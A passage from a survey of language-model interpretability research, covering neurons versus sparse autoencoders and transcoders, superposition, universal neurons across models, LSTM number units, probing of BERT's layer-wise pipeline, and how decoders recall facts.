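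By the time these layers had become common, many researchers had turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature has one meaning, even where neurons have several. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Both compute a weighted sum of fixed vectors, as a feed-forward layer does.

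*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the extra network is worth training. The researchers ran a standard set of tests on the original memories and on the learned features. In one test, a language model reads texts that activate a feature, describes the feature, and uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. One of the researchers also inspected 50 features of each kind without knowing which kind they were. The results below are for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

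| What the researchers tested | Score for descriptions (0 to 1) | Share of the layer's variance preserved (%) | Features with no clear pattern, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All memories | 0.710 | 100 | 36 |
| Only the ten most active memories | 0.772 | 16 | 32 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.782 | 70 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 0.790 | 64 | 23 |
| Layer with random weights | 0.679 | 100 | not tested |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the learned features offer only a limited advantage. The human check supports this for sparse autoencoders, though its only annotator was also an author. The automatic scores are harder to interpret. The full set of memories scored only slightly above a layer with random weights. Keeping only the ten most active memories for each token raised the score nearly to the autoencoder's, but those ten preserve only 16 per cent of the variance in the layer's output. The stated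 margins of error are also larger than any of the differences in the description score.

Other tests gave mixed results. The autoencoder was more likely to split a simple concept, such as words beginning with "S", across several features. It was better at separating properties that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession, but Ye and colleagues found the scores on this test very unstable.

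The methods can score similarly and still find different things. Ye and colleagues paired each memory value with the transcoder feature whose direction was closest. Only 5.7 per cent of memories had a near match, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, while 41 per cent had nothing above 0.3. Conversely, 66 per cent of transcoder features resembled no memory. The transcoder may have split memories with several meanings into simpler parts, or it may have learned features that the layer does not use. This comparison cannot rule out the second possibility, which is a serious one because earlier work had found that sparse autoencoders produce meaningful features even from a transformer with random weights.

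## What single neurons respond to and control

A neuron's memory key determines what activates it, and its memory value determines what it adds, but the neuron may still have no single recognisable role. Before transformers became dominant, researchers found a few neurons with clear roles in recurrent networks. These networks read a text one word at a time and update a hidden state, and each neuron is one coordinate of that state. Papers published between 2015 and 2017 described neurons that tracked brackets, the length of a sentence and the sentiment of a review. NLP researchers then searched for such neurons systematically, and circuits researchers later ran a very similar test on GPT-2. Both communities also found neurons that each respond to several unrelated things, which led many circuits researchers to stop using neurons as their unit of analysis. In 2026, several groups argued that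 this had been a mistake.

### Translation neurons that recur across models

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Bau, Belinkov and colleagues reasoned that a neuron is probably important if separately trained models all develop a similar one. They trained 18 LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. Fifteen translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, and three reproduced their English input. The three models for each output language learned from different parts of a collection of United Nations documents. They studied the 500 neurons in the top layer of each model's encoder.

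Let $x_i^m$ be the activations of neuron $i$ in model $m$ over all the words of a text. The simplest score for the neuron is its strongest correlation $\rho$, positive or negative, with any neuron in any other model:

$$\mathrm{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{j,\; m' \neq m} \left|\rho\big(x_i^m, x_j^{m'}\big)\right|$$

A stricter score finds the neuron's best match in each of the other models and uses the weakest of those matches. Another score measures how well the neuron can be predicted from all the neurons in a different model, since that model may spread the same information across many of them.

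In an English–Spanish model, setting the 50 top-ranked neurons to zero lowered the translation score by 15 to 20 BLEU points under all three rankings, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 or 3. Bau and colleagues also ranked directions, which can combine many neurons, and erasing the top five directions lowered the score by 15 points. Much of the information the model used to translate was therefore spread across multiple neurons.

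Many of the top neurons had little to do with grammar. A word's position in the sentence explained 92 per cent of the variance in one neuron, and the identity of the current word explained 94 per cent in another. Some of the damage may therefore have come from the decoder losing information about word position.

Other neurons had a linguistic role. One in an English–Arabic model was usually positive for present-tense verbs such as "recalls" and negative for past-tense verbs such as "published". It was also negative for "held", which has no past-tense ending, but it was weakly positive for nouns such as "videos", presumably because of the final "s". Its best match in a French model had a correlation of −0.69 (the sign is arbitrary), compared with −0.33 for the best match in a model that only copied English. The weaker match makes sense because a model can copy a verb without working out its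 tense.

Bau and colleagues then tried to control translations by changing a neuron's activation at one word before the decoder ran. They checked whether the corresponding word in the Spanish translation had the intended property.

| Intended change | Neurons altered | Best success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present tense | 1 | 67 |
| Present to past tense | 1 | 49 |
| Grammatical number | 5 | 37 |
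| Gender | 5 | 21 |

The most successful tense setting lowered the BLEU score by about 2 points. When a change from present to past failed, the Spanish usually had no tensed verb at that point, so the neuron still had some effect. Altering more neurons did not help with gender, and Bau and colleagues suspected that gender and number are spread over more neurons than tense is. The success rates are somewhat inflated because the test ignored whether the translation still made sense. For example, a large change to a number neuron made the model translate "The interested parties" as "Gran útil", which is singular but means roughly "great useful".

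An overlapping group looked for neurons by starting from linguistic labels. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, trained a linear probe on the activations $z_i$ of LSTM translation and language models and ranked neurons by the size of their weights $\theta$ in the probe. The training loss was

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid z_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

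where $l_i$ is the label of word $i$. The $\lambda_1$ term pushes most weights to zero, which leaves the neurons the probe needs most. The $\lambda_2$ term spreads weight over neurons that carry the same information, so that the probe does not drop one merely because it duplicates another.

The models used few neurons for small, fixed classes of words, such as determiners and conjunctions, and many more for open-ended classes, such as verbs and place names. But the probes beat a rule that gives each word its most frequent label by at most 6 percentage points, and in French they sometimes did worse, so most of what they decoded could have been the word's identity.

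### Two units that store grammatical number

The most detailed of these early studies was *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019), which examined how an LSTM predicts "greet" rather than "greets" after "The boys near the car". The network had two layers of 650 neurons and had learned to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. The researchers set each neuron to zero in turn and measured how often the network still assigned the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one.

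Only two neurons, both in the upper layer, brought accuracy on the hardest sentences down to around chance when removed. One mattered for plural subjects and the other for singular ones. A dash in the table means that accuracy fell by less than 10 per cent.

| Test sentences | Intact network (%) | Without the plural unit (%) | Without the singular unit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy greets" | 100 | – | – |
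| "The boys near the car greet" | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| "The boy near the cars greets" | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| Natural sentences | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

An LSTM's design explains how a single unit can hold on to number. Each unit has a stored value $C_t$, which changes at every word $t$ according to

$$C_t = f_t\, C_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde C_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(C_t)$$

Here $\tilde C_t$ is a candidate for the new value, and the gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$, which take values between 0 and 1, control forgetting, input and output. The gates multiply each coordinate separately, so it is reasonable to examine a single coordinate, as it is in a feed-forward layer but not in the residual stream.

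Lakretz and colleagues recorded the gates and found roughly the behaviour the task requires. At "boys", the plural unit clears its old value and stores a new one. During "near the car", its forget gate stays close to 1 and its input gate mostly close to 0, so "car" does not overwrite the stored value. The output gate opens when the verb is due, and the unit's output weights then favour plural verb forms over singular ones.

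The network still handled the easy sentences after every ablation because it also stores number in another way. Lakretz and colleagues trained a probe on all the other units to recognise the subject's number. The probe worked for the first few words after the subject, but around the second noun it was wrong almost every time, because those units encode the number of the latest noun. The two dedicated units therefore matter most when another noun comes between subject and verb. They also help over longer gaps without a noun, as in "The boy openly and deliberately greets", where removing the relevant unit lowered accuracy from about 99 to about 80 per cent.

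Lakretz and colleagues also found a unit that tracks whether the network is inside an embedded phrase such as "near the car". It has strong connections to the two number units, which suggests that syntax helps determine when those units store and release a number. They report that their key findings held in networks trained from other random starting points. The paper describes the components and connections of what would later be called a small circuit, and it includes causal tests. It was published two years before circuits researchers began to publish on language models.

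### The same test on GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, asked Bau and colleagues' question about transformers. They correlated the activations of every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models over 100 million tokens. Between 1 and 5 per cent of neurons were universal, meaning that they consistently activated on the same inputs as neurons in the other models.

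| | Bau and colleagues | Gurnee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 18 recurrent models, mostly for translation | Five GPT-2 models |
| Difference between them | Training texts and output language | Random starting point |
| Neuron | Coordinate of the encoder's hidden state | Hidden unit of a feed-forward layer |
| Measure | Strongest correlation with neurons in other models | Correlations between all pairs of neurons |
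| Main result | The 10% that recur most matter far more than the 10% that recur least | 1–5% of neurons recur |
| Typical roles | Position, word identity, brackets, tense | A few families, including neurons that adjust the output distribution |

The methods are nearly the same, but the percentages measure different things. Bau and colleagues ranked all neurons without setting a threshold for calling one universal, so their top 10 per cent is not an estimate of how many recur. Their test was harder in one respect, because their models were trained on different texts and most pairs of models translated into different languages. A neuron that recurs across such models is not a product of one particular training set.

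Gurnee and colleagues found that the neurons usually had a clear interpretation, and that patterns in the neurons' weights suggested several ways they affect the output. Some neurons switch off attention heads, presumably by directing the heads' attention to a sink. Others widen or narrow the distribution over next words, or raise or lower the probability of a whole set of tokens. None of these roles would be easy to find with linguistic labels, since treebanks don't mark how uncertain a reader should be about the next word.

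*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reported an experiment closer to Bau and colleagues' erasure test. Removing universal neurons from five newly trained GPT-2 models significantly raised the loss, and removing those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect. More than 80 per cent of the neurons that were universal at one point in training remained universal later. Recurring neurons therefore seem to matter in both kinds of network, but most GPT-2 neurons do not recur by this measure.

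### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

In 2020, circuits researchers working on image models described a neuron that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to unrelated things are called polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons. The hypothesis relies on the fact that a space with $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions but many more that are nearly perpendicular.

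A layer with four neurons can show how this would work. Six concepts each activate a different pair:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Contracts | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| French | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rain | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chess | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bread | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the activations of neurons 1 and 2, a later layer can detect dogs by computing

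$$\max(0,\; a_1 + a_2 - 1)$$

This gives 1 for a text about dogs and 0 for a text about any one of the other concepts. But when a text mentions both dogs and bread, all four neurons are active and all six concepts appear to be present. Superposition is therefore useful only if concepts rarely occur together. Someone who examined only neuron 1 would see it respond to dogs, contracts and French, but would not find anything they have in common.

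Anthropic researchers showed in 2022 that very small networks learn such arrangements. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account, describes one that had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons. The 2022 result made superposition a credible explanation for large models, but the researchers had given the small networks a task that was hard to do any other way.

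Studies of language models offered some support. The few neurons that Elhage and colleagues could interpret in 2021 responded to short phrases, close to the input. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and colleagues trained probes limited to a handful of neurons, an approach similar to Dalvi and colleagues' penalty on weights. In early layers, they found phrases that could be detected from a combination of polysemantic neurons but not from any single neuron. In middle layers, some broader properties, such as whether a text is in French, seemed to have dedicated neurons.

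Anthropic also tried to prevent superposition by design. A softmax linear unit multiplies each neuron's input by that neuron's share of a softmax over the layer:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

If the inputs to four neurons are 4, 0, 0 and 0, the active neuron outputs about 3.8. If all four inputs are 2, a vector of the same length, each neuron outputs only 0.5. The function thus penalises spreading a concept over several neurons. It made more neurons interpretable at first glance, but made the models worse at predicting text until the researchers added an extra layer normalisation. They came to suspect that the normalisation helped partly by allowing superposition again through small activations.

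NLP researchers gave similar warnings without relying on the idea of superposition. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences that most strongly activated particular BERT neurons. The sentences from one data set often shared an obvious theme, but those from another data set had a different theme. A neuron can therefore seem to have a single meaning because the researcher has looked at only one kind of text.

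In 2022, Antverg and Belinkov criticised the use of probes to rank neurons, as Dalvi and colleagues had done. A probe may score well because the ranking is good or because the probe itself is good, and the neurons that encode a property may not be the ones the model uses. Belinkov had co-authored both of the 2018 papers on neurons, so he was partly correcting his own earlier work.

NLP critics called for more varied texts and for interventions, whereas circuits researchers took the superposition hypothesis to imply that neurons were the wrong thing to study. Anthropic (2023) gave this as the reason for its work on sparse autoencoders, arguing that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". Its researchers could not form any hypothesis about the typical neuron in a one-layer model, and instead trained an autoencoder to split the layer's activity into features. In an automated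 OpenAI study the same year, only about 1.7 per cent of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reported that the learned features were largely universal between models. That looks much better than the 1 to 5 per cent of neurons found to be universal, though the two results come from different models and tests. Anthropic later trained autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, to test whether the method would work at scale.

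### About 200 neurons for verb agreement

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that part of the case against neurons rested on a comparison that put them at a disadvantage. Earlier studies compared learned features with the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output. Those are coordinates of the residual stream, and there is no reason to expect each one to be meaningful on its own. The activations of the hidden units inside the layer are more suitable for the comparison.

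Arora and colleagues tested this on verb agreement, the same problem that Lakretz and colleagues had studied, in Llama 3.1 8B. They used four kinds of sentence, including "The secretaries near the cars have". For each kind, they chose the components that contributed most to the gap in logits between the right and wrong verb forms on 300 pairs of examples. They then set all the other components of the same type to their average activations and measured faithfulness on 40 new pairs:

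$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the average gap in logits, $C$ the chosen circuit, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component averaged. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also removed the circuit and kept everything else, in which case the same ratio should be 0.

About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb form, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. Circuits made from the layers' outputs had to be roughly 100 times as large as those made from activations. Using activations instead of outputs closed much of the gap between neurons and the features of sparse autoencoders, and a better method for estimating each neuron's contribution closed the rest. Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the model itself, whereas an autoencoder reproduces a layer imperfectly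 and leaves an error that nobody can interpret.

In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons for the intermediate step from city to state, and changing these neurons' activations changed the model's answer.

Two hundred is a tiny fraction of the model's roughly 459,000 feed-forward neurons, although it is far more than the two number units in the LSTM. The counts are not directly comparable, since Arora and colleagues count the same neuron separately at each position in the sentence. An LSTM also has to carry the subject's grammatical number past every intervening word in its hidden state, while a transformer can use attention to fetch it from the subject. A small circuit also does not show that each of its neurons has one meaning, since all 200 could be active for quite different reasons in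 other texts.

### The claim that most neurons have one main job

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that networks mostly do not store features in superposition. Cammarata had worked with Chris Olah on the image circuit that first suggested superposition, and had started the OpenAI study that found few interpretable neurons. In the image circuit, a feature for cars seemed to disappear into a set of neurons for dogs, as though the network were storing it there for later layers to extract. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network reads that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published example.

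The image model's last layer originally had almost no interpretable neurons. With an improved architecture, but the same size and training data, Cammarata judges 99 to 100 per cent of them easy to interpret. According to Cammarata, smaller versions of the model use broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network has several. If networks resorted to superposition when they ran short of neurons, the smaller versions should mix unrelated concepts instead.

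Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with gated feed-forward layers. Neurons in these layers can have positive or negative activations, so the audits cover each sign, or pole, separately. Roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata thinks many of the apparently unrelated responses developed from a single earlier one. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" during training, and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

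Cammarata warns against relying on the 90 per cent figure, which depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one theme or several. Counting poles separately also raises the share, since a neuron with a different job for each sign counts as two clean poles. The figure contrasts sharply with Ye and colleagues' 2025 blind check of a smaller model, which found no clear pattern in most neurons. Differences in the models and in how closely researchers examined each neuron may explain part of this contrast, but not necessarily all of it.

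*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The feed-forward layers of such a model consist of many separate blocks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the selected experts' activations on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. The model's performance therefore depends mostly on the strong activations, which is a reason to give them more weight when describing a neuron.

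Tigges and colleagues then traced what drives each neuron and what later components do with its output, and sorted these cases into modes, or groups with the same function. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, which a second model used to predict its behaviour. The predictions distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a description that separates a neuron's texts from random ones may not separate them from closely related ones.

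A harder test was to predict the neuron's activation on each token. When Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's strong activations with the predicted ones, they repaired 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from removing it. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard to do with a description that only fitted old examples. Even so, Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

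### What activates a neuron and what it adds

Most of the evidence for polysemanticity concerns the texts that activate a neuron. But whatever the text, a feed-forward neuron adds a multiple of the same output vector $w$. It can therefore respond to unrelated texts and still have a single effect on the residual stream.

Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes "John" more likely, for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. An automated description based on the neuron's activating texts did not mention John. A list of the tokens that $w$ favours would not have shown this effect either, because the neuron produces it through negative activations and so adds $-w$.

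To interpret such vectors more generally, they used the Jacobian lens, which lists the words a vector tends to make more likely. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This suggests that the texts that activate neurons were a poor guide to what the neurons do, though it does not contradict the older findings about what activates them. The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so it may miss part of what a neuron adds. The figure is also a percentage of cases rather than neurons, so it does not estimate how many neurons are polysemantic.

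A fact may be spread over many neurons, even when each neuron's output is readable. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, which fits the poor results of editing individual knowledge neurons. The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact.

In 2018, Bau and colleagues looked at the words that activated a neuron, then changed its activation to see what happened to the translation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, applied the same two ideas to safety. They selected neurons by the texts that activate them and by what they add, without any labelled training data. The neurons detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the model's behaviour about as well as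 trained methods did.

### Replies from sceptics

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, asked whether Goodfire's result about weak activations holds beyond one model. The group tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. The table covers the dense models, which have no separate experts.

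| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as model size increased. Even if every neuron had a short, accurate description, a full account of how the largest Gemma model predicts one token would have to cover hundreds of thousands of neurons. This is a reason to doubt that neurons will make whole models easy to understand. It is not evidence that neurons are polysemantic, because a larger model could also use more neurons that each have a narrower meaning.

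inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure leaves out an expert that is active for every token. With this expert included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than 7.8. (Ranking all of them together instead reduces the share it needs to 12 per cent.) The router may make neurons look more selective as well, because each expert receives only some of the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, and its own test of Cammarata's 90 per cent figure is still to come.

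testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire's conclusions rest on, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues might have done. The post suggests trying gibberish, patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt, and attempts to make a model break its rules. Unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations was one of the original reasons for studying circuits, so descriptions that hold only for ordinary text would be of limited use. The post also proposes a simple standard for any explanation of a model's behaviour, which is whether it is more informative than just reading the prompt.

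Other researchers doubt that superposition was ever likely in neurons, regardless of the audits. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in feed-forward layers. The stream needs much more compression because every layer communicates through the same few thousand coordinates. If the neurons were in superposition as well, interference between unrelated concepts, such as dogs and bread, would create too much noise, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. On this view, sparse autoencoders may still be useful for interpreting the residual stream, even if feed-forward layers can be studied one neuron at a time.

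## The order of processing across layers

Language software used to work as a pipeline. One program labelled each word's part of speech, the next used the labels to parse the sentence, and later programs identified names, worked out who did what to whom, and linked pronouns to what they referred to. In 2019, NLP researchers reported that BERT's layers follow roughly this order, although nobody had trained BERT to do any of these tasks. From 2022, circuits researchers described a sequence of stages in decoder models too. Both sequences start by processing nearby words and end by predicting a token, but the evidence for a fixed order in between is weaker.

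### The classical pipeline in BERT

To find out where BERT holds each kind of linguistic information, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) froze the model and trained probes that could draw on many layers at once. Their paper, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, uses two measures. For the first, the probe for a task receives a weighted mixture of the vectors from every layer:

$$h_i = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell\, h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}(a)$$

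Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and the probe learns the coefficients $a$ along with its other parameters. If most of the weight falls on high layers, those layers are presumably the most useful for the task.

The second measure uses a series of probes. One has access only to the input embeddings, the next also to layer 1, and so on up to the top. If $\Delta_\ell$ is the improvement in the score when the probe gains access to layer $\ell$, the expected layer for the task is

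$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

Suppose a network has four layers, and a part-of-speech probe scores 60 on the embeddings, then 80, 88, 90 and 90 as each layer is added to its input. The improvements are 20, 8, 2 and 0, so the average layer number, weighted by improvement, is 42/30, or 1.4. This is the expected layer. A coreference probe that goes from 50 to 55, 65, 75 and 80 has an expected layer of 2.5.

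Tenney and colleagues found that the tasks followed the textbook order across the layers: part of speech, parsing, types of names, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference. Probes for grammar also concentrated their weights on fewer layers than probes for meaning did.

The two measures gave different locations for this in the network. In the larger BERT, which has 24 layers, scores improved most in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of the examples. A probe can predict many labels early on from shallow statistics, but hard cases may need much higher layers. The expected layer is an average over easy and hard cases, so it is not necessarily where BERT does the task.

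Tenney and colleagues also followed individual sentences through the smaller BERT and found that the order did not always hold. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", "toronto" is a team that lost. By layer 2 or 3, the probes identified it as the thing being smoked, but they only changed its type from a place to an organisation between layers 3 and 7. The word's role, which should be decided later in a pipeline, was decided first here and may have helped to correct its type.

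A sentence beginning "china today blacked out a cnn interview" followed the textbook order more closely. The probes relabelled "today" as part of a proper name in layers 3 to 5 and changed its type from a date to an organisation in layers 4 and 5. In layers 6 to 9, they began to label it as the agent of "blacked out".

### Short and long examples

A pronoun may be twenty words away from the name it refers to, whereas a name is usually only a few words long. If BERT needs more layers to connect distant words, the order of tasks across layers could arise just because their examples span different distances. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, 2021) tested this with seven tasks on the smaller BERT. It reproduced the original results, then sorted the examples by the distance between the words involved. For coreference, semantic roles,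 parsing and relations between pairs of nouns, the expected layer rose as examples with greater distances were included.

A difference in length can even reverse the order of two tasks. In the invented figures below, parsing has a lower expected layer than name labelling for both short and long examples. Each task's overall figure is the average of its figures for short and long examples, weighted by how common each length is.

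| Task | Short examples | Long examples | Share of long examples (%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 3 | 6 | 90 | 5.7 |
| Labelling names | 4 | 7 | 10 | 4.3 |

Parsing can seem to happen later than name recognition even when it happens earlier at each span length. Slobodkin and colleagues produced this reversal in BERT by limiting the parsing examples to spans of nine or more tokens and the names to spans of three to five.

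Giving two tasks the same mix of lengths sometimes widened the gap between them and sometimes narrowed it. In one case the gap grew more than fiftyfold, by 1.24 layers, and in another it shrank by 86 per cent. Choosing a separate mix for each task could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks.

That is a serious problem for any single published ranking, but seven tasks can be ordered in 5,040 ways, so the order is far from arbitrary. Slobodkin and colleagues also did not probe for parts of speech, so their results do not challenge the first step of the pipeline.

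Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined the pipeline in 2022 and found no conclusive support for assigning surface features, syntax and meaning to separate groups of layers. They found stronger regularities when they also considered token positions, training time and random starting points, and concluded that depth may not be the best way to explain how BERT works.

Even if the order were reliable, it would only show the order in which probes can decode information from BERT's layers. BERT may use that information in a different order or not use it at all. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 transformers and found that the syntax probes extracted did not predict how well a model did on targeted tests of English grammar. The idea that models process syntax before meaning has persisted despite such criticism. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*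 (2026) describes it as an emerging consensus about large language models and partially confirms it with a geometric method.

### Three training objectives on the same data

BERT recovers a masked word at that word's own position, while a decoder predicts the next word, so there is no reason to expect the same order of processing across their layers. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) isolated the effect of the objective by training six-layer transformers with the same architecture, text and starting weights to predict the next word, recover masked words, or encode a sentence for translation.

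They then measured how much a token's vector reveals about which token it is. Because the vectors are continuous and have 512 coordinates, Voita and colleagues sorted five million of them into 10,000 clusters per layer and computed the mutual information between the token $t$ and the cluster $c$:

$$I(T;C) = \sum_{t,c} p(t,c)\,\log\frac{p(t,c)}{p(t)\,p(c)}$$

This is zero if knowing the cluster does not help one guess the token, and it grows as the cluster narrows down the choice.

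| Training objective | Information about the current token | Information about its position | Change from one layer to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | Falls steadily | Fades | No steady trend |
| Masked word | Falls, then recovers in the top two layers | Fades | No steady trend |
| Translation | Falls much less | Mostly kept | Shrinks steadily |

Voita and colleagues explained these paths by noting that each vector has to support a prediction at its own position and provide information to other positions. A next-word model can drop details of the current word that do not help predict what follows. A masked-word model first builds a general representation of the context, losing some information about the word's identity, and then reconstructs the word. The translation encoder makes no predictions itself, and the decoder needs information about which words were in the input.

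Grammar followed the same pattern. Voita and colleagues used labels, called supertags, that specify what a word combines with on its left and on its right. In the next-word model, the left part of the label first became more important, then less important as the right part formed. In the masked-word model, the whole label became less important towards the top layers. This could explain why Tenney and colleagues found that the highest layers of BERT contribute less to many tasks.

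Earlier work on recurrent networks supports the same conclusion. Blevins and colleagues found in 2018 that information about phrase structure rose and then fell across the layers of a language model, but kept rising up to the top layer of a translation encoder.

Corrupting the input during training matters as well as the objective. Rare words strongly influenced other positions in every layer of the next-word model and in the first layer of the translation model, but not in the lower layers of the masked-word model. When Voita and colleagues randomly replaced 10 per cent of the input words while training the next-word and translation models, this extreme influence disappeared. An earlier paper led by Voita had described first-layer translation heads that attend to a sentence's rarest words, and the team now suspected that these heads were a product of overfitting.

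These results suggest that in larger models, the lower layers of encoders and decoders should resemble each other, since both have to gather context. The upper layers should diverge, with BERT's representing the current word again and GPT-2's representing the next one. Voita and colleagues studied models with only six layers, but they obtained the same results for two language pairs, several amounts of training data and different random starting points.

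### Recalling a fact in three steps

A tokeniser may split the name "Pietro Mennea" into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". In a decoder, only the last piece can attend to all the others, so the whole name first becomes available there. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens at that position and how the result reaches the end of the prompt. The study used about 1,200 facts each for GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), keeping only facts that the model got right.

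To follow the information, they stopped the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions over several consecutive layers. They set those attention scores to minus infinity, as a causal mask does for later tokens. For a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple", recall seems to proceed as follows:

1. At the last token of the subject's name, early feed-forward layers add many things associated with the subject. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for "Iron Man" include "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark".
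2. Information about the relation, here "is owned by", reaches the last position of the prompt. Blocking it lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 per cent.
3. In higher layers, attention heads at the last position take the wanted attribute from the subject. Blocking attention to the subject there lowered the probability by up to 60 per cent.

Geva and colleagues found evidence for the first step by reading the subject's vector in the output vocabulary. They measured what share of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. This share rose through the layers to almost half. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at the subject's position reduced the share by about 88 per cent, while switching off attention layers reduced it by less than 30 per cent. Part of the rise may come from the method, which is unreliable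 in early layers, but the share was still increasing in the last few layers, where the method works better.

For the third step, the researchers checked whether the top token of any attention layer's output matched the model's answer. It did for 68 per cent of the facts in GPT-2 XL, compared with 31 per cent for feed-forward layers. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average when they read the subject's own vector, so the attention heads do more than copy that vector's top token. Extraction fell by up to half when the attention layers received an earlier version of the subject's vector, which shows that step 3 depends on step 1.

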